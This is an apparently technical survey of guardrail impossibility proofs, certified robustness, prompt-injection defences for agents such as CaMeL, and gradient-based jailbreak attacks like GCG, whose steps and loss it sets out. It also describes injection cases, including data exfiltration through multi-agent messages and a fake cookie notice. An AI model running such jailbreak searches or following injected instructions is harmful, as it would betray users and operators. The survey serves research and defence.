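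The theorems support the claim that no fast filter works for every possible model. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. The theorems do not rule out filters that work well on a particular model, filters that read its internal activations, or filters that are about as capable as the model itself.

### Is there always a prompt that works?

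Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, drew the much broader conclusion that, for any policy, some prompt will get past it. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A journal published the paper in May 2026, and the following month NIST announced it as a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. It runs as follows:

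1. Choose a large number n, and consider statements of the form "no program of length n or less prints the prompt x", where x is a forbidden prompt.
2. There are only finitely many programs that short, but infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could prove it for one of them. A program could then go through all prompts and proofs in order, stop at the first success and print that prompt.
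4. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so for large n it is shorter than n. It prints a prompt that supposedly no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

The checker can therefore never prove these true statements. But they are about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev concludes from the unprovable statement that a jailbreak will succeed, which does not follow. For example, a guardrail that blocks everything is finite and no prompt defeats it, although it is useless. Vassilev also extends the theorem to models that limit prompt length. There are finitely many such prompts, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle.

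According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a guard can block exactly the forbidden outputs of a model that can produce any text only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether a given output is allowed. If the policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that run programs. If "dangerous" depends on what a program computes, no guard can block exactly the dangerous programs, and any finite blacklist misses some of them.

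These results apply to policies such as "never write a program that will delete the user's files", since no method can predict what every program will do. They matter less for a policy that bans certain short texts, where the obstacle is the number of possible prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, too many for either a developer or an attacker to check.

Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the disputed step. The proof does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works, so defenders can keep searching for weaknesses themselves, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Vassilev told NIST that the aim is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford.

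## Defences with guarantees, and what the guarantees cover

Certified robustness is proved, so no later attack within the stated constraint set can overturn it. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is about 40%, whereas the best accuracy measured only by running attacks is about 75%. Certificates for language models cover only a few narrow kinds of attack. Some designers of AI agents therefore accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and build the surrounding system to limit the harm it can then do.

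### Carrying bounds through the layers

Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest values each neuron could take under any permitted attack. It starts with the range of each pixel and goes through the network one layer at a time. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no permitted attack can change the answer.

Suppose an input x has the value 5 and an attacker can change it by up to 1. Two neurons read it:

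A = ReLU(2x − 6) and B = ReLU(x − 2)

ReLU, a very common component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers "cat" if the score A − B + 1 is positive. When x is between 4 and 6, A is between 2 and 6, and B is between 2 and 4. The interval for the score therefore runs from 2 − 4 + 1 = −1 to 6 − 2 + 1 = 5, and the proof fails because this interval includes negative scores. But A is lowest when x is 4 and B is highest when x is 6, and x cannot be both at once. The true score is x − 3, which stays between 1 and 3, so the network is robust here.

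Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping each neuron's value as an expression in x. The expressions are exact in this example, but they become approximate when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, because ReLU bends at zero. If the input z can range from −1 to 3, for example, linear bounds place the output between 0 and the line 0.75 × (z + 1), which includes many values that the neuron never takes for a given z.

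The bounds loosen with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimates and adds its own. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) measured the worst loss that interval bounds allow in untrained networks at a large budget of 24/255. This loss was about 11,000 for a small convolutional network, 870,000 for a slightly deeper one, and 2 × 10^16 for a ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers.

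An exact verifier can split each ReLU neuron into two cases, positive input and negative input. Thirty such neurons give about a billion combinations. Good verifiers rule out many of them early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The two problems are linked because ReLU networks can compute logical operations. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1. Such operations can be combined into a network that has an adversarial example only if some combination of inputs makes a given formula true.

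Adversarially trained networks are especially hard to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a seven-layer network that kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A leading verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images. They then trained a second network of the same design on a mixture of two losses, one computed on attacked images and the other from interval bounds. The interval loss pushes the weights towards values that keep the bounds narrow, and the verifier certified 35.8% of test images. Training with tighter linear bounds gives worse results than training with intervals, apparently because the tighter bounds make the loss harder to optimise.

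A method that needs less computation uses a single number, the network's Lipschitz constant L (its steepest slope). Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each already give 1,024, usually far above the true value. Designers therefore build layers whose constant is exactly 1, for example by restricting the weights to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. An input change cannot alter the answer if its ℓ2 size is smaller than the gap between the top two scores, divided by L√2. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.4, the guaranteed radius is 0.28, or 72/255, and computing it takes one pass through the network.

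*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certified 68.6% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius and 81.7% at half that radius, using synthetic training images. The paper also scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, where earlier Lipschitz networks had stopped improving at much smaller sizes.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works with networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classify many such copies, and return the most common answer. If the network labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability pA and any other given label with probability at most pB, the vote stays "cat" for every ℓ2 change shorter than

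R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst case among all networks that answer "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies. The network whose vote is easiest to overturn divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. The boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the image, or 0.64 in distance. An attacker who moves the image by 0.64 reaches the boundary, where the network still answers "cat" on half of the noisy copies. Every other network with the same vote is at least as robust. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

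Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius R. Even if the network labels all 100,000 noisy copies "cat", we can say with 99.9% confidence only that pA is above 99.993%, which caps R at 3.8σ. That certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 gives little protection against an attacker who can change every pixel. Changing each of d values by e produces an ℓ2 length of e√d, so a radius of R covers changes of up to R/√d per value. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, this is 0.64/55.4, or about 3/255. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. To guarantee that radius with σ = 0.5, the network would have to label 99.97% of the noisy copies correctly.

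The loss is greater for larger images. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so dividing by √d shrinks the radius by a factor of 388. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, which guarantees protection against changes of only up to a third of one colour level in every value. More noise would extend the radius, but it also hides the object. Their network with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 44% for the one with σ = 1.

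The guarantee per value need not shrink as dimension grows if the extra pixels only show the same scene in more detail. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise. If an image has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can both double. Because √d also doubles, the guarantee per value stays the same.

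### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same budget

For a budget of 2/255, smoothing now gives the better certificates on CIFAR-10. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) converted an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ one and certified 71.8% of images. At 8/255, the highest figure in the comparison by Melis and colleagues comes from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). That paper proved that standard Lipschitz networks cannot achieve good ℓ∞ certificates on some datasets, and introduced SortNet, which avoids the problem by sorting values inside the network.

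| ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Seven layers, adversarially trained | 88.7% | about 0% | 72.4% |
| 2/255 | Seven layers, trained for certification | 79.2% | 65.1% | 68.4% |
| 8/255 | Seven layers, adversarially trained | 73.6% | about 0% | 42.0% |
| 8/255 | Seven layers, trained for certification | 53.7% | 35.8% | 36.7% |
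| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% | not reported |
| 8/255 | Record network of Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | none | 75.3% |

Most of the gap arises because the seven-layer networks, from Melis and colleagues, are far smaller than the record-holding network and were trained on far fewer images. These differences put even the adversarially trained one 33 points below the record at 8/255. Training the same design for certification lowers accuracy under attack by another 5 points. Loose proofs account for less than 1 point, since the verifier certifies nearly every image that AutoAttack fails to break, so better verifiers would help these networks very little. Larger networks might be much more accurate under attack, but interval bounds become useless in them.

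The drop in clean accuracy is the more serious drawback. At 8/255, training for certification lowers clean accuracy by 20 points, and the resulting network misclassifies almost half of all unaltered images.

Lipschitz networks have grown much larger, but their strong results are for small ℓ2 budgets. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, which allow ℓ2 changes twelve times as large, the network's accuracy was 21.0%. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) certified 12.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, large enough to cover the 8/255 ℓ∞ budget.

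A certificate also proves only that an answer is stable. As Brau and colleagues note, a network that is confidently wrong about an image can have a valid certificate for that answer. Published certified accuracies exclude such cases because the testers know the right labels, but a system in use has no labels to check against. It also cannot detect whether someone altered the image before it arrived. An attacker who exceeds the budget can produce an image that the network labels wrongly and still certifies. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more security than certificates provide.

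### Certificates for text

For text, a certificate needs a list of permitted edits instead of a distance. In the most studied case, an attacker can replace words with synonyms from a fixed table. Random testing is a poor guide to robustness here too. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found that for 91% of the sets of substitutions it examined, classifiers were very likely to resist random changes, even though harmful substitutions existed almost everywhere.

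*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted smoothing to this problem. The method randomly replaces words with synonyms, classifies many versions of the text and takes a vote, which requires only queries to the model. An attacker's substitution has a limited effect because a word and its synonym have similar lists of replacements. If the two lists always share 95% of their entries, one substitution shifts at most 5% of the votes, and four shift at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A vote of 75% to 25% would then fall to about 56% to 44% at worst, so the prediction would not change. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker adds a word, rearranges the sentence or uses a synonym that is missing from the table.

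For chatbots, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposed erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt to get it past the filter. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original harmful prompt. If the filter labels that version as harmful, the method blocks the request, whatever tokens the attacker added.

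The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. If they can go anywhere in a prompt that ends up 120 tokens long, there are more than 10^22 versions to check. More checks also mean more false alarms, because one mistake is enough to block a safe prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of safe versions independently, 21 checks would block 19% of safe prompts. The certificate also assumes that the filter recognises the harmful request without the extra tokens, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request until the filter misses it.

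Smoothing a chatbot by voting over randomly damaged prompts has a similar weakness. Suppose the defence deletes each token with probability q, and the attacker controls 20 tokens. The attacker can influence any copy in which at least one of those tokens survives, and all 20 are deleted with probability q^20. To guarantee that most copies are unaffected, q must be about 97%, which also deletes almost all of the user's own prompt. A useful guarantee needs a further assumption, such as that the attack stops working when a few of its characters change. This may be true of garbled strings but need not be true of a fluent, persuasive request.

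### Limiting what a fooled model can do

AI agents read emails, web pages and files, any of which may contain a prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that current general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. It recommends restricting agents so that untrusted text they read cannot trigger harmful actions.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known design of this kind. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to Bob:

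1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Bob. It never sees the notes.
2. An interpreter runs the program and passes the notes to a quarantined model, which writes the summary but has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against security policies.

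If the notes contain an instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it and write an odd summary. But the program has no line that sends anything to a stranger, and text in the notes cannot add one. The policies guard against a different attack, which changes a value that the program uses. For example, if the program took Bob's address from the notes, an attacker could substitute another address, and a policy could block the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

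Independent tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, confirm that CaMeL resists attacks but completes fewer tasks and uses more computation. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. When there was no attack, it completed 29 of 97 tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 68. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the banking tasks with two newer models. CaMeL completed about 70% of them with its policies switched off and 37.5% with its policies on. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an unprotected agent on a typical task.

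Many of the failures occur because the program must be written in full before any of the data has been read. If a file is missing, an ordinary agent can look elsewhere, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes that step. Stronger models anticipate more of these problems. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by an average of 22 percentage points across five models, but by 13 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

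The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent never showed this text to its own privileged model, but included it in a message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. These attacks were not very strong, as GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the argument for multi-CaMeL rests more on its design than on these results.

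The interpreter can contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raises a variable's secrecy label only when the program changes the variable. If a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL still labels it public. They built a replacement agent whose interpreter has machine-checked proofs that labels follow all such flows. The agent lets the privileged model mark specific untrusted values as acceptable before seeing any of them. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on.

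Other successors change the policies or the information the agent receives. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about the order of events over a whole run, because CaMeL's policies check each step separately. Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw gives the model short summaries and reference numbers in place of sensitive documents, and a trusted program carries out only the exact action approved under the policy. With SecureClaw, the agent completed 61% of the AgentDojo tasks, and 0.64% of attacks succeeded.

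Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write long programs with about 40 branches for the situations that might appear on screen. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, the protected version completed 57% within five attempts and 28% on the first. An attacker still could not add new steps, but could influence which branch the program took. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and clicking it took the agent to the attacker's website. Checks by additional models did not reliably stop this.

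Tracking where data came from cannot secure every task. Attacks on the agent of Garby and colleagues succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs, and in both the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Labels can show that the request came from a file, but not that it is false. The system can refuse all such payments or ask the user to approve each one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built a related system called FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that tracking the source of data reduced the number of approval requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, with no loss in completed tasks.

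## Experiments on optimising attacks over text

Attack success rates are the main evidence about the robustness of language models, but they depend on how well the attacker searched, and text is much harder to search than images. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two text attacks on problems known to have solutions, and the better attack solved 11% of them. Later attacks are stronger, but they still miss many prompts that work, and most need too much computation to be practical in adversarial training.

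### Why PGD has no small steps to take

PGD works on images because a colour value can move from 100 to 102, and the slope of the loss usually changes little over that distance. Tokens can't be changed in small steps like this because their numbering is arbitrary, so token 501 need not resemble token 500. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes with those. Embeddings could vary continuously, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, only 32,000 embeddings correspond to text a user can type.

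Many attacks leave the user's request unchanged and add a suffix to it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix can take 32,000^20 forms, or about 10^90. Changing one token of an existing suffix gives 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps, and computing the exact loss for each one requires a separate run of the model. In October 2026, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* still described this search as a hard combinatorial problem.

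### Forcing the first words of a reply

The attacker also needs a loss, which is less obvious than for a classifier because a chatbot can comply with a request in countless different words. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tried to force only the opening of the reply. If x is the prompt and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the chosen opening, the token-forcing loss is

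L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_(H−1))]

Suppose a company has trained its chatbot to refuse to write poems, and an attacker wants a reply that begins "Sure, here is a poem about rain". The model gives "Sure" a probability of 1% as the first word and, after "Sure", gives the rest of the phrase a combined probability of 60%. The whole opening therefore has a probability of 0.6%, and the loss is 5.1. A suffix that raises the probability of "Sure" to 50% lowers the loss to 1.2. Computing the loss takes only one run of the model, because the model processes the prompt and the target phrase together and outputs the probability of every target token at once.

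The method relies on the model continuing as it began, which it often does. Forcing only the first word, "Sure", would be less reliable, because a suffix such as "never mind, tell me a joke" also makes that word likely. Zou and colleagues therefore used openings that repeat the request.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

GCG, the search that Zou and colleagues designed for this loss, uses the gradient to choose which token swaps to test. It represents each token as a one-hot row of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this row by the model's embedding table gives the token's embedding. This calculation also works when the entries are fractions, so the loss has a gradient g with one value for each entry. Replacing token a with token b changes entry a from 1 to 0 and entry b from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in the loss is g_b − g_a.

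The attack then works as follows:

1. Start with any suffix of 20 tokens.
2. Run the model once forward and once backward to get the slopes for all 640,000 entries.
3. At each position, make a shortlist of the 256 tokens with the largest predicted falls in the loss.
4. Create 512 candidate suffixes. Each one changes a randomly chosen position to a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on all 512 candidates and compute their exact losses.
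6. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, and go back to step 2. Repeat this 500 times.

The exact evaluation in step 5 is necessary because the gradient describes the loss only very close to the current token. Imagine moving gradually from one token to another, with t going from 0 to 1, and suppose the loss along the way is

2 − 0.5t + 0.8t²

At t = 0 the slope is −0.5, so the gradient predicts a loss of 1.5 after the swap. The true loss at t = 1 is 2.3, which is worse than the starting loss of 2. The lowest loss is 1.92, at about t = 0.31. An attacker changing an image could take a small step and stop there, but the text attacker can only stay at 0 or jump to 1.

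The shortlists contain 5,120 swaps, and GCG tests 512 candidates at each step, which cover at most a tenth of those swaps. It keeps the best candidate even if that candidate is worse than the current suffix, so the loss sometimes rises.

### Earlier searches and continuous relaxations

The gradient estimate comes from *HotFlip* (2017), an attack on a classifier that read text one character at a time. *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible character swap from one forward and one backward pass, and that it pursues several promising sequences of swaps in parallel. The attack was fast enough on that small classifier to use in adversarial training. AutoPrompt applied the idea to language models in 2020. It tests replacements at only one position per step, whereas GCG draws candidates from all positions. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training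 Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that attackers have also used such swaps to write passages that rank highly in search results.

Other designers replaced the discrete problem with a continuous one. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA, which learns a weight for every token at every position. For 20 tokens, that is 640,000 numbers. Following the formula set out in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the attack adds random noise g to the weights Θ and turns each row into a mixture of tokens:

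π_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_k exp((Θ_ik + g_ik)/T)

The temperature T controls how mixed the result is. If two tokens have weights of 2 and 1 and we ignore the noise, the first makes up 73% of the mixture at T = 1 and more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the weights, and the attacker draws real text from them at the end. Another method, PEZ, rounds its embeddings to real tokens before every query, much as attacks on image defences keep a rounding step in the forward pass.

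Neither method worked well against chat models. Zou and colleagues compared all four on Vicuna and Llama 2, two open 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023. The first two columns of results give the share of 100 exact strings that each attack got the model to output. The last two give the share of forbidden requests that Llama 2 made a reasonable attempt to fulfil.

| Attack | Vicuna, exact string | Llama 2, exact string | Llama 2, separate suffix for each request | Llama 2, one suffix for all, new requests |
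|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 56% | 84% |

The last two columns for GCG show a weakness in its search. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones. When GCG optimised a separate suffix for each request, only 56% worked, although a suffix that only has to work on one request should be easier to find. The separate searches probably missed many suffixes that would have worked.

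GCG suffixes also worked on models that the attacker could not inspect. Zou and colleagues built several suffixes on open models and tried each on commercial ones. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Some companies soon blocked these attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies made their models more robust or added filters.

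### Rounding back to tokens

A mixture of tokens can have a low loss even when no single token does. In the example above, a mixture of 69% old token and 31% new token has a loss of 1.92. Rounding it to the nearest token gives the old token again, which has a loss of 2, so the attack has not reduced the loss.

PGD can still work if the attack limits this rounding error as it runs. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) gave each position a set of non-negative token weights that add up to 1. After each gradient step, a projection restores these conditions by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting negative results to zero, which removes most tokens from the mixture. A second projection pushes the remaining weight towards fewer tokens. The attack then takes the heaviest token at each position, computes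 the loss of that real text, and saves the best text so far.

On one model, this cut the choices at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. With 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, PGD succeeded 87% of the time, GCG 83% and GBDA 40%. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal phrases, so a useless answer could count as a success. Geisler and colleagues reported that PGD was up to ten times faster than GCG, though PGD sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better text.

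Other methods handle the conversion differently. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) keeps the weights valid as it updates them, so it needs no projection. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) optimises all the embeddings at once and adds a penalty to help them round to valid tokens.

Without such measures, rounding can make an attack fail completely. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found a single embedding that kept reasoning models from finishing their answers. The attack consistently failed when the attackers replaced this embedding with the nearest real tokens, because rounding moved the embedding too far for the attack to work.

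Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip the rounding and feed embeddings straight into the model. Such attacks are fast and usually succeed, but they can't be carried out through a chat window. Schwinn and colleagues consider them mainly a tool for developers.

Some attacks need no gradients. Best-of-N, for example, randomly changes a prompt until one version works. GCG's garbled suffixes are easy for filters to detect, but requiring readable text during the search often makes the search fail. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in many words over several rounds, to suggest more natural prompts.

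### Tokenisation, the wrong target and random replies

A list of tokens that works during the search may change when it is converted to text and tokenised again. If the search finds the tokens "sun" and "light" side by side, the attacker has to send "sunlight", which the model may read as one token with a different embedding. Careful attack programs therefore convert each candidate to text and back, and discard any that change. An attacker who controls the tokens directly avoids this problem and can also choose how the text is split. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) found that unusual ways of splitting the same text can mislead models, and that training on random splits reduces this weakness.

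The token-forcing loss also measures something other than the attacker's real goal. In one attack on Gemma 1.1, an open model from Google, GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, and the model then completed the answer harmlessly. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed opening with the model's own replies. Their attack maximises

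E[R(y)], with y drawn from p(y | x)

where R(y) is a score from 0 to 1 that a second model gives to reply y for how harmful it is. The attack collects up to four replies and gives each a weight equal to its score minus the average score of the others. If the scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first reply has a weight of 0.8 and each of the others has −0.27. The search then looks for prompts that make the first reply more likely and the others less likely.

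With this objective, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 35% to 73%. The gain was proportionally larger, from 2% to 23%, against a version defended with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. On a subset of requests, GCG reached 50% against the defended version when the search started from harmful answers that the undefended model had given. A developer who had tested only with the standard loss would have concluded that the defence stopped almost every attack.

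The same study shows that little of GCG's success depends on the gradient. Under the same selection rule, the attack did worse when Geisler and colleagues chose candidate swaps at random than when they used gradients. But random swaps with the new objective for choosing the best candidate beat standard GCG by a wide margin.

In normal use, replies are also sampled at random, but many tests check only the most likely reply. These tests can miss a prompt that only occasionally produces a forbidden answer, which an attacker could get by sending the prompt many times.

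### Problems with known solutions

In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues published a study of whether chat models resisted text attacks because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak.

The experiments began with two existing methods, GBDA and ARCA. ARCA improves a prompt by changing one token at a time. The attacker could add 30 tokens to a conversation and had to make the model output a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no chat training. It succeeded 61% of the time on a chat version of LLaMA with no safety training, and 8% on Vicuna, whose training discouraged toxic replies. GBDA's success rates on the same models were 16%, 10% and 1%. Some of ARCA's few successes on Vicuna were doubtful because the test only searched for the toxic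 words, so it counted a reply in which Vicuna swore and then added that it was joking.

Taken alone, these results suggest that safety training works. Carlini and colleagues then tested the attacks themselves on GPT-2, using problems whose solutions they had found in advance:

1. They took a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack", which the model nearly always continues with "Obama".
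2. They put many different token sequences in front of it, up to a million, and recorded what the model wrote next. After "The first name [Barack", for example, the likely continuation is a closing bracket.
3. They chose a continuation that occurred about once in a million tries and made it the target.
4. They gave each attack the target and asked it to find any sequence that produced it.

The target text was harmless, but a strong attack should find a solution whatever the target is. The table shows the share of problems each method solved, first with as many tokens as the known solution and then with more.

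| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by design, because the problems came from brute-force search. The other columns show that both attacks usually fail even when success is possible, so their failure on Vicuna was not evidence that Vicuna was robust. But the problems also do not show that working prompts for Vicuna existed. The test is also hard, because its solutions occur once in a million tries, and an attack that fails it might still find more common ones.

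Attacks using images provided the evidence of weakness that text attacks had not. Carlini and colleagues attacked three open systems that accept pictures as well as text, including Mini GPT-4, which uses Vicuna as its language model. These systems convert a picture into embeddings and pass them to the language model alongside the text. Pixels can change gradually, so PGD could adjust the picture until the model was likely to begin its response with toxic text. The attack started from random noise and ran for up to 500 steps, with practically no limit on how much it could change the picture. It succeeded every time on all three systems and needed only small changes.

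Vicuna could therefore produce the forbidden text when an attacker controlled its input embeddings. A picture can create embeddings that no token has, so this did not prove that a text prompt would also work. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that one would, and GCG soon supported the conjecture by getting Vicuna to attempt 99 of 100 forbidden requests.

Even with better attacks, testing a model with only one can be misleading. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested five attacks on the standard version of Llama 3 8B. GCG succeeded on 39% of 100 forbidden requests, but at least one of the five succeeded on every request. The comparison is not exact, because GCG could only add a suffix and some of the others could rewrite the request. Still, a developer who relied on GCG would have seriously underestimated the model's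 vulnerability.

Testers of image defences can detect a weak attack by letting it change the image without limit, since it should then always succeed. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check does not work for chatbots, because attackers may already write anything and automated attacks still often fail. They propose training a model to reveal a secret key only after a particular hidden input, so that testers know a solution exists and can measure how often an attack finds one. They acknowledge the main objection, that such artificial tasks may miss real weaknesses. For example, people discovered that putting a forbidden request in the past tense fooled many models.

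### The cost of training on text attacks

In adversarial training on images, each attack takes about 20 passes through the network. A full GCG attack evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce one training example.

R2D2, a 2024 method for adversarial training on text, reduces the computation spent searching for attacks by reusing old suffixes and improving them a little at a time. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 used 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes per example, or about five GCG steps. R2D2 took 26 minutes to process one batch of 256 examples on a single AI chip. In similar training runs reported by *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), updating the model's weights took less than 3% of the computation,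 and the search for attacks took nearly all the rest. The computing budget allowed only four to seven rounds of training, depending on the model.

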